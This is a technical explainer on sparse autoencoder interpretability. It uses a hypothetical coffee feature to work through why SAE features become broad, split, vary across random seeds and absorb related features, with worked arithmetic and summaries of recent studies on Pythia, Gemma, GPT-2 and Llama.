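In a simple example, four drinks appear equally often: coffee, espresso, latte and cappuccino. Each drink's vector is the sum of a shared part v, of length 1, and its own part, of length 0.5, which is at right angles to v and to the other drinks' own parts. Only one feature is available to represent all four drinks. Which way should its decoder vector point?

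The feature could copy a single drink, say coffee, and rebuild it exactly. For espresso, it would then fire at the strength that brings its copy of coffee as close to espresso as possible. Espresso's squared length is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the copy recovers 0.8, so the squared error is 1.25 − 0.8 = 0.45. Latte and cappuccino have the same error, so the total is 1.35.

The other option is the average of the four vectors, which contains all of v and a quarter of each drink's own part. For espresso, the average leaves out three quarters of espresso's own part, or 0.375, and adds 0.125 along each of the other three drinks' own parts. The squared error is 0.375² + 3 × 0.125² = 0.1875. The error is the same for every drink, so the total is 0.75.

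The broad feature gives a much lower reconstruction error, but it represents none of the drinks exactly. It discards most of the difference between espresso and latte, even though the model's vectors contain that information.

Without the part that the four vectors share, copying one of them leaves an error of 0 on that vector and 0.25 on each of the other three, or 0.75 in total. Averaging all four leaves 0.1875 on each, which is also 0.75 in total. The broad feature is then slightly worse, because it has to fire on all four members, which increases the sparsity penalty. A shortage of features can therefore explain a coffee cluster, but it gives much less reason to expect a single feature for coffee, tax law and Korean text.

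The result also depends on how often each drink appears. If coffee makes up 70% of the cases and the other drinks 10% each, a frequency-weighted average has a mean error of about 0.12, only slightly better than the 0.135 from copying coffee. The average's direction is close to coffee's, so it rebuilds the rare drinks much worse, with an error of about 0.32 on espresso and 0.03 on coffee. A feature like this would look like a plain coffee feature to someone who saw only its strongest examples.

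These comparisons assume that features are scarce. When they aren't, the training objective may not favour the merger. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, for an idealised SAE that finds the best activations for each vector without the restrictions of an encoder. Two features that point in similar directions can merge if at least one of them is always active, but coffee and tea are both absent from nearly all text. For mutually exclusive categories that are each absent at least half the time, Dorrell finds that no small change to separate features reduces the loss, however much their directions overlap. So overlap in the model doesn't by itself force an SAE to have a broad drinks feature, and a wider dictionary has room for separate ones.

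In Dorrell's analysis, a feature can also become broad by including concepts that occur only within a larger one. If a dictionary has a feature for dogs but none for labradors, the best dog feature includes some of the labrador direction, even when that direction is orthogonal to the dog direction, because this reduces the error on labradors by more than it adds on other dogs. In the same way, a coffee feature could include part of the direction for espresso machines, if these appeared only with coffee and had no feature of their own. This is related to feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts.

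### When several members are present at once

In the example of the four drinks, each vector contained one drink. But some tokens may carry several related concepts, such as coffee, barista and pastry, after attention has spread the topic of a café to them. In the preprint *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when one shared feature is more efficient for such tokens than a separate feature for each concept. HiPACE is also the name of their testing method.

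Their loss charges a fixed price λ for every active feature, however strongly it fires. (The loss of a standard SAE charges for strength.) Suppose that k members of a family are active at once. Each contributes the shared direction v, of length 1, and its own part of size α along a direction r, at right angles to v and to the others. The activation vector is

x = k v + α (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)

There are two ways to rebuild it:

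- A single parent feature along v fires at strength k. It rebuilds the shared part and misses the k own parts, each of which has a squared size of α². The cost is λ + kα².
- A child feature for each active member rebuilds x exactly. The cost is kλ.

The parent is cheaper when λ + kα² is less than kλ. Moving the terms in λ to one side gives λ(k − 1) > kα², so the boundary is

λ > α² k / (k − 1)

With four active members and α = 0.5, the boundary is a penalty of 0.25 × 4/3, or about 0.33, per active feature. At a penalty of 0.4, the total loss is 1.4 with the parent and 1.6 with the children. At 0.3, it is 1.3 with the parent and 1.2 with the children, so using the children is better. If the members differ less, with α = 0.2, the boundary falls to about 0.053. So the more alike the members are, the lower the penalty at which a single broad feature gives a lower loss.

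When only one member is active, the parent feature is never the better choice, because it doesn't reduce the penalty for active features and still misses the part specific to that member. This is consistent with the example of the four drinks, because the dictionary there had too few features. In HiPACE's calculation, every member can have its own feature, and the penalty comes from using several at once.

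Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that a general parent feature takes over from more specific features. Most researchers use the word when a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over.

The first test of the boundary used artificial data that met the theory's assumptions. The observed boundary was within 15% of the predicted one in all 30 settings, but this test compared the losses of the two options directly, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Trained SAEs are a harder test, and they came close to the predicted crossover in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 members, the SAEs kept a parent feature alongside features for individual members.

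The test on a real model used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and public SAEs with 32,768 features. The families came from WordNet, for example fruit with apple, banana and pear. For each family, the researchers estimated the boundary from the model's activation vectors. They also measured how closely the SAE's decoder directions matched the family's shared direction, and subtracted the average match for its members. Families with a low boundary should have a large gap in favour of the parent, so the correlation should be negative. It was:

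| Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 used to develop the measure | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| Held out | −0.605 (75 families) | −0.914 (41 families) |

All four correlations control for family size. For comparison, the researchers replaced the members of each held-out family with members of other families 500 times. None of these random groupings produced a correlation as strong as the real one in either layer (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 draws).

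The held-out result is respectable evidence, but the measure behind it was developed after an earlier test failed. Zhang and colleagues had registered that test in advance, based on how often a family's members shared the same most active feature. They needed a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41. They traced this to family size, since members of a small family are more likely to share a top feature by chance, and then developed the new measure. They settled on it before scoring the held-out families. The measure also differs by layer. Layer 6 uses the average of the members' vectors, while layer 11 uses their main direction of variation. When they used the average in layer 11, the result was no better than many of the random groupings (p = 0.108).

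The test may also be weak evidence for the formula. In the theory, k is the number of members active at once. Nobody can observe that directly, so the estimate uses family size instead. For families of 4 to 10 members, k/(k − 1) only varies between 1.33 and 1.11. With family size held constant, almost all the remaining variation in the boundary comes from α, the size of the members' own parts. The correlations then show only that families with similar members have a more prominent shared direction in the dictionary. That supports the general idea, but other theories of SAEs would probably predict it too.

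In a final experiment, adding a family's parent direction to the model's activations in layer 6 raised the parent category's score by 0.0523, and adding a child direction raised it by the same amount. Adding a random direction had almost no effect. So the model again seems to respond to the part that the parent and child directions share, whichever feature supplies it.

### Why neighbours get a weak response

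A coffee feature can respond to tea without representing it. If the activation vector contains tea at strength 2, tea contributes 2 times the overlap between coffee's encoder row and tea's decoder direction to the coffee feature's value before ReLU. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, call this overlap the cross-gain.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the cross-gain from tea to coffee is 0.4, that coffee's effect on its own score is 1, and that the bias is −0.5:

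| In the activation vector | Score of the coffee feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee at 2 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | fires at 1.5 |
| Tea at 1 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | silent |
| Tea at 2 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | fires at 0.3 |
| Tea at 6 | 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 | fires at 1.9 |

This is the interference that comes with superposition. It would explain weak activations that are more varied than strong ones, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature's responses to other tourist attractions. But in the last row of the table, tea at high strength activates the feature more than ordinary coffee does, so interference doesn't always produce weak activations.

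Whether a feature appears to respond to a word can depend on the type of SAE. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that a ReLU feature responds regardless of what the other features do, whereas in a TopK SAE stronger features can keep it from firing. A weak response to tea would then disappear from a passage with many stronger features but might remain in a short, plain sentence, so tea could look like a trigger in one text and not in another, even when used in nearly the same sense.

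Training counteracts some of this interference. Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features each. When they forced the encoder and decoder to use the same directions, features that often fired together ended up nearly at right angles to each other. When they let the directions differ, as most SAEs do, the decoder directions of such features stayed aligned but their cross-gains were close to zero, so the decoder could use the overlap with little effect on the encoder. In a version with shared directions and a learned bias, the bias closely matched the value that would cancel the average interference.

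It can cancel only the average, so individual texts will still have too much interference or too little. The pressure is also strongest on features that often fire together. Coffee and wine seldom do, so their cross-gain may be larger. The analysis doesn't cover what switches a feature on, only features that are already active. Interference is therefore a plausible explanation of weak firing and follows from how an encoder works, but how much it contributes to the coffee cluster is unknown.

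Some features look broad only because researchers apply an SAE to text unlike its training data. Dorrell tested SAEs for GPT-2 small that were trained on English web text. One feature responded to islands and beaches in that kind of text, but to nested indentation in computer code. Examples drawn from both would make the feature seem to respond to unrelated things, though it has a clear theme in ordinary prose.

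### Telling the causes apart

The causes can act together. A shortage of features produces a coffee cluster only because the model's vectors already have something in common, and interference needs overlapping directions too. But each cause predicts different extra triggers and responds to different changes:

| Cause | Likely extra triggers of a coffee feature | A sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
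| Shared contexts | tea, espresso, cocoa | The words can replace each other, and their vectors overlap in the model itself |
| Topic spread through attention | mug, table, Africa | The response disappears when "coffee" comes later in the sentence |
| Correlated storage | barista, Starbucks | The vectors overlap even for single words, and less so in a model whose training text rarely joined them |
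| Too few features | relatives with no feature of their own | The reconstruction errors on espresso all lean in the same direction |
| A price on active features | concepts present at the same time | The cluster narrows when the penalty falls and the width stays the same |
| Interference in the encoder | tea or wine, usually weakly | The response disappears when an exact search for the best activations replaces the encoder |

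The most informative first step is to examine the model's own vectors, without the SAE. Researchers could record the vectors for "coffee", "espresso" and "mug", first alone and then after a sentence about coffee, and measure how much they overlap. Overlap between the isolated words would suggest shared contexts or correlated storage, while overlap that appears only after the sentence would suggest attention. If a simple classifier can tell espresso from coffee using these vectors but the feature responds to both alike, the model represents a difference that the feature doesn't. Other features might still represent it, so researchers would also need to check the SAE's reconstruction errors.

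The same steps would help explain why a coffee feature fires on a kitchen appliance word such as "toaster". If it does so only in passages that have already mentioned coffee, attention is the likely cause, and toasters, like "Africa", aren't part of the feature's subject. If it fires on the word alone and the two vectors overlap, the model probably stores kitchen words together. If the vectors don't overlap at all, the connection between coffee and toasters exists only in the SAE.

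## What happens to a broad feature when the dictionary grows or is retrained?

If a coffee feature is broad because its dictionary has too few features, a wider dictionary should replace it with narrower ones. Researchers have seen this happen to many features and call it feature splitting. Features can also change when researchers retrain an SAE at the same width. Both kinds of change help show whether a broad feature belongs to the model or only to one dictionary.

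### From one feature to eleven

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same small model. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a code that represents computer data as letters and digits. The middle dictionary had three. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third followed no obvious rule, but it fired on "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, and this suggested that it responded to encoded text. When the researchers decoded the strings that activated each feature most, only the third feature's strings contained readable text. The largest dictionary had many more base64 features.

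The split between letters and digits helps to predict the next token. The tokenizer combines two digits in a row into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another in a base64 string. The digit feature therefore gives digits much lower scores as next tokens than the letter feature does.

Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues reported feature splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionary of about 1 million features had one "San Francisco" feature. The dictionary with 4 million features had two in its place, and the one with 34 million had eleven.

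A larger dictionary also covers subjects that a smaller one leaves out. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features, for example, but the researchers found nothing related among the nearest features in the smallest. Even in the largest, the researchers found features for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They found that a dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that ever fire. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion such features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If the same rule held for the Llama SAEs with 32,768 features,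 a concept would need to appear about once in 33,000 tokens. "Ristretto" is surely rarer than that, though "coffee" may well be common enough.

A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Bricken and colleagues traced features for mathematical and scientific prose through their three dictionaries and found that features could merge as well as split as the dictionary grew. We therefore can't assume that every narrow coffee feature in a wide dictionary comes from a single broad one.

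### Two explanations of splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a model has a large set of very specific features, many of them in tight groups, and that an unlimited dictionary would recover them all. A small dictionary covers each group with one less specific feature. If so, a small dictionary gives a fair summary of the model, and the splitting of its broad features in a larger dictionary reveals detail that was already there.

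The narrower features differ in which words they promote. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose raises the scores of general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest, a version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

But splitting can also lower the training loss without revealing anything new about the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

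The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose blue and square have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Separate features for blue and square each fire at 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A combined feature pointing halfway between them fires at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the vector exactly, so the combined feature gives the lower loss, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

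A wide dictionary might likewise have one feature for coffee at home and another for coffee at work, even if the model just adds its representation of the drink to its representation of the place. The evidence from promoted words doesn't rule this out, because a feature that combines "the" in technical prose with machine learning would probably promote "dataset" too.

### Moving features between dictionaries

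To find out what a larger dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

For each feature in the larger SAE, the researchers found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They classed the feature as novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma), and as a reconstruction feature otherwise. Adding a novel feature to the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error. Adding a reconstruction feature tended to increase the error, because its output then included the same information twice. The researchers therefore replaced the similar features in the smaller SAE with these reconstruction features.

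One novel feature in the 1,536-feature SAE fires on "make sure". The most similar features in the 768-feature SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to it. On text that activated this feature, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE seems to have missed some information rather than just describing it coarsely.

Of the 1,536 features, 657 (43%) were novel. The other 879 each closely resembled at least one of the 768 features in the smaller dictionary. So at these small widths, much of the growth went into new subjects rather than finer versions of old ones.

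However, that count depends on the threshold. In the four-drinks example, each drink's own part was half as long as the shared part, so an espresso feature would have a cosine of 0.92 with the broad drinks feature. Leask and colleagues' rule would class it as a reconstruction feature. If each drink's own part were 1.5 times as long as the shared part, the cosine would be 0.69 and the espresso feature would count as novel, even though it would still have split from the drinks feature.

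Some reconstruction features were close to several features in the smaller SAE, as we would expect if they were combinations like "blue square", and this led to a second experiment.

### Taking narrow features apart

Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activation vectors. The original SAE had 49,152 features, and the meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct their directions from 2,304 units, using about four for each direction. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to write explanations for these units.

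The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into units for mobile phones, operating systems and, more surprisingly, Californian cities.

To check the breakdowns, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini the explanations of one feature's units and asked which of five features they described. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This shows that the units are related to the features, but GPT-4o-mini might need only one telling label, such as "astronomy", to pick the right answer.

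The units also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE worked only slightly worse. So narrow features in a large dictionary look partly like sums of broader features in a small one. A Starbucks feature, for instance, might be the sum of features for coffee, brands and Seattle, which would make those broad features components of the Starbucks feature rather than blurred versions of it.

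The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. The other 45% may include what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, so its training rewards sparse sums whether or not the model uses them. Leask and colleagues conclude that the features of large SAEs are often not atomic, meaning they divide into smaller parts. That seems right as a description of the directions, but it doesn't show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

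Both explanations of splitting therefore have some support. Wider dictionaries capture information that smaller ones miss, and they also learn combinations that reduce the sparsity penalty. We can't tell which has happened to a particular coffee feature just by seeing it split.

### Retraining with another random seed

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If its features existed in the model independently of the SAE, the seed should have little effect on which ones it finds.

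Early evidence suggested that retraining produces similar features. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two small models that differed only in their random seeds. A typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the closest feature in the other dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter test. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160m, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They then matched features one-to-one between the SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

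By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had poor explanations, but some had good ones. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 on a test of how well it distinguished text that activated the feature from text that didn't. The nearest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words.

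Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The researchers call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, as about 52% did, and unstable if it reappeared in 5% or fewer, as 10% did. The 75% average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the 2026 study used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and compared only the decoder directions.

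The type of SAE made a large difference:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

All three rows come from the same layer of the same model, so the differences must come from the SAEs. The most stable type also gives the worst reconstruction, so we can't just treat its features as the true ones. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

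### How much data a feature needs

The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's test of shared features:

| Type of SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
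| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active features for a whole batch of tokens rather than for each token. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the result with 500 million, but most features were still different. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same coffee feature.

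Less strict matching can be misleading. In the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of features, but only 2.2% were similar enough to count as shared. One ReLU feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, was matched to a feature in the larger run that fired on mathematical expressions and code.

These figures may even slightly overstate the overlap. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Different seeds would probably have reduced the overlap. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE in the collection, so a coffee feature that recurs in several layers is also weaker evidence than it appears.

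### Is a coffee feature the model's own?

The general coffee feature 18/9463 has a fair chance of reappearing in a retrained SAE, judging by the kinds of features that do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that explanations of stable features more often describe phrases, grammatical roles or broad meanings, while those of unstable features more often describe spelling, capitals or punctuation. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. This suggests that the feature that fires on "coff" is less likely to reappear than the one that fires on coffee in three languages. But Ronge and colleagues examined only one SAE for each layer, so we don't know whether either would.

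Stable features also matter more to the output. Switching them off damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than switching off four times as many unstable features. The researchers switched off more unstable features to compensate for how rarely they fire.

Even when a feature has a good explanation, the SAE has to be retrained to check whether the feature is stable. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many features still had explanations that scored well, but very few were stable.

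A feature that reappears when the SAE is retrained from different starting weights isn't an accident of those weights, but it may still be an artefact of the training objective, which every run shares. If that objective favours a "blue square" feature, the feature may appear every time, even if the model represents blue and square separately. Changing the width or type of SAE is a better test for this.

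The model may still have the information after a feature disappears. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features lie mostly in a part of the activation space with fewer dimensions than the part covered by stable ones. This part is much the same from run to run, but the SAEs divide it differently.

They used artificial data made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions to show how this can happen. Eighty were spread through the whole space, and the other 20 were crowded into a plane. SAEs recovered nearly all of the 80 every time. The features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. The researchers say this is enough to explain instability but may not be the only explanation.

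A retrained dictionary might lack our coffee feature and still contain everything the feature represented, spread over different features. In that case, the region the feature covered would come from the model, but the SAE would have set its boundaries.

### Groups of related features

Features that are close together tend to have related meanings. Templeton and colleagues mapped the features around an immunology feature and found separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and vaccines. A cluster for legal immunity was further away.

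In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that fire in the same texts also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features fired in each block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the features twice, once by how often they fired in the same block and once by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions.

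The two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than expected by chance. In a second test, a simple classifier predicted a feature's group from its direction and scored 74 standard deviations above chance. These figures show that the agreement is real, but they don't measure how close it is, because with thousands of features even a weak pattern can score far above chance.

The groups were also much broader than a coffee cluster. Two groups roughly separated code and mathematics from English prose. A third group separated short messages and dialogue from long scientific papers. This fits the idea that the model stores words from the same scene close together, but it doesn't show whether coffee, barista and Starbucks form a group of their own.

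Li and colleagues also looked for a finer pattern, in which the same relation always corresponds to the same step between directions. For example, the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the one from Switzerland to Bern. If coffee and beer followed this pattern, the step from coffee to café would match the one from beer to pub. The researchers first searched among SAE features and found mostly noise. The pattern became much clearer in the model's activation vectors once they removed directions unrelated to meaning, such as one for word length.

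### Features as tiles on a curve

A standard SAE gives each feature a single direction, so the feature can vary only in strength. That suits a concept that is more or less present, but some concepts vary in other ways. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activation vectors for concepts such as days, colours and temperatures in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They found smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Days of the week, for example, form a loop. When the researchers moved an activation vector gradually from Wednesday's position to Thursday's, the probabilities of the model's next tokens also changed smoothly.

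An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, the same few features fire everywhere on the curve, and their strengths together give the position, like coordinates on a map. In the second, each feature covers one stretch of the curve.

Coffee drinks can illustrate the difference. Suppose, purely as an example, that the model arranges them by milk content along a quarter of a circle. Espresso is at (1, 0), latte is at (0, 1), and a drink with a moderate amount of milk is at (0.71, 0.71). Two features, one pointing towards espresso and one towards latte, can rebuild every drink exactly, but both must fire for anything in between. With tiles, only one feature fires for each drink, at the cost of some error. For equally spaced tiles, the largest squared error is:

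| Number of tiles | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.01 |

If each active feature adds 0.1 to the loss, the two coordinate features add 0.2 for a drink in the middle of the range. The worst-case loss is 0.25 with two tiles but only 0.14 with four. In a wider dictionary, tiles can therefore give a lower loss than coordinate features, and the broad coffee feature splits repeatedly. The curve has no natural boundaries between tiles, so there is no final set of coffee features.

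Tiles could also explain why features change with the seed. Suppose three features are spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle, with one firing at a time. If the data are spread evenly, turning all three by 60 degrees doesn't change the average error. Each new feature would then have a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one, below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that real SAEs are unstable because different tilings can be equally good. That may explain some of the instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features respond mostly to word fragments and punctuation, which a model wouldn't obviously represent along smooth curves.

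In practice, SAEs seem to mix the two methods. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the Llama layer and found that rebuilding each curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions, so the SAEs weren't using a compact set of coordinates. But the features also overlapped, so they weren't neat tiles either. On the curve for years, some features fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, while others followed the decade.

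We don't know whether coffee forms a curve of this kind. Days and temperatures have a natural order, and so might drinks with different amounts of milk, but coffee, Starbucks and a grinder don't. Part of the coffee cluster may vary smoothly while the rest is a set of related things.

Researchers could also treat a block of several dimensions as one feature, instead of a single direction. A coffee block would be active whenever coffee was present, and the position within it would distinguish espresso from latte. Researchers would then no longer have to choose between one broad feature and several narrow ones. But standard SAE features have only one dimension each, so researchers have to group them into blocks after training.

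Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by how they fire. Features that share a curve either fire together or, if each covers a different part of it, rarely do. Their method, which tracked both patterns, correctly grouped nine features for colours, days and temperatures, but grouping by decoder direction didn't. This need not contradict Li and colleagues, whose groups contained thousands of features. Decoder directions may separate code from prose without showing which features belong to the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround, because many features have mixed roles that blur the groups.

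### Is there a right width?

Leask and colleagues found that reconstruction error for GPT-2 fell with every doubling of the dictionary's width, from 2.72 at 768 features to 1.14 at 98,304. The gains were shrinking, with the last three doublings reducing the error only from 1.46 to 1.14, but they hadn't stopped. If the model had a fixed number of features, we might expect them to stop once the dictionary was large enough. Wider dictionaries may also be less repeatable, as Paulo and Belrose found that the share of features common to two seeds falls as the width increases.

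This evidence doesn't rule out the existence of a right width. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small models and say they are uncertain whether a unique and complete set of indivisible features exists. They recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task. Some newer SAEs avoid part of the choice by training general and specific features together. Description length, which measures how compactly a dictionary records the activations, is a possible task-independent criterion for choosing a width.

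For now, the best width depends on the purpose. A narrow dictionary may be enough to detect whether a text is about coffee, and a broad feature helps with this. We would need a wider dictionary, or a block of features, to see how a model distinguishes espresso from latte. A claim about how the model organises coffee needs evidence from more than one width. If espresso and latte stay close together at several widths and with several seeds, the model probably groups them, even if no single feature covers both every time.

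## Why does a broad feature stay silent on some of its own examples?

A wide dictionary may have a Starbucks feature as well as a general coffee feature. We would expect both to fire on "Starbucks", but often only the specific one does. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. It differs from feature splitting, in which the broad feature disappears, because here the broad feature remains but fails to fire on some of its examples.

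These gaps can mislead anyone trying to work out what belongs to the coffee cluster. If a coffee feature fires on "espresso" but not on "Starbucks", the apparent split between drinks and brands may come from the SAE rather than the model.

### Why a gap lowers the loss

Suppose the model represents coffee with a direction c, and whatever is particular to Starbucks with a direction s. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. Plain "coffee" has the vector c and "Starbucks" has the vector c + s. An SAE with a feature for each concept can rebuild "Starbucks" exactly in two ways:

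- Both features fire at 1, and their decoder directions are c and s. The sparsity penalty is 2λ.
- Only the Starbucks feature fires, at 1, and its decoder direction is c + s. The sparsity penalty is λ.

The second way incurs a lower penalty, so training favours it, just as it can favour a "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features. If the penalty also includes the length of the decoder direction, the difference is smaller but doesn't disappear.

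For this to work, the coffee feature has to fire on c but not on c + s. An encoder row of c − s does that, because it gives 1 for plain coffee and 1 − 1 = 0 for Starbucks. The feature's decoder direction is still c, so the exception for Starbucks is only in the encoder.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that partial absorption helps, a result that Shi and colleagues restate in their survey. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The coffee feature's encoder row is c − δs, and the Starbucks feature's decoder direction is s + δc. On "Starbucks", the coffee feature fires at 1 − δ and the Starbucks feature at 1, so the rebuilt vector is

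(1 − δ)c + (s + δc) = c + s

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. The average sum of the two activations is

P(coffee without Starbucks) + (2 − δ) × P(Starbucks)

This falls steadily as δ rises. If one token in 1,000 is about Starbucks and nine are about other coffee, it falls from 0.011 to 0.010. The reduction is small, but reconstruction error doesn't offset it. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only solutions of this form, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary has gaps.

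SAEs trained on artificial data also develop these gaps. Chanin and colleagues built vectors from four directions and trained an SAE with four features on them. When the directions occurred independently, each feature matched one direction. When one direction occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the feature for the general direction stopped firing on vectors that contained both.

Absorption can happen even when the specific concept sometimes appears without the general one, as when text about Starbucks is about its share price. In a variant where the specific concept occurred with the general one 95% of the time, the general feature fired on the pair at 0.67 instead of 1. In another variant, where the general concept varied in strength, its feature fired at only 0.22 when both concepts were at full strength, and not at all when the general concept fell to 0.75. A weak response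 to "Starbucks" could therefore be a sign of partial absorption, even if the model represents the word as fully about coffee.

### A feature for S that misses "short"

To find gaps in a real model, researchers need a concept that is clearly present or absent in each token. Coffee is a poor choice because people could disagree about whether "mug" counts. Chanin and colleagues used first letters. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few worked examples followed by an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activation vector at "dog".

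For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property directly from activation vectors. They used 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. For each letter, they chose the feature whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction. If the probe detects the S in "short" but the feature for S doesn't fire, the vector contained the information and the feature failed to detect it.

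No SAE did as well as the probe. A letter feature can fire on words without the letter, which lowers its specificity, or fail to fire on words with it, which lowers its sensitivity. The letter features tended to be specific but not sensitive in SAEs with few active features per token, and sensitive but not specific in SAEs with many.

Feature 6510 in a layer 3 SAE seemed to respond to words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. In a test prompt, it fired on every S word except "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired on that word instead.

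Feature 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the rebuilt vector.

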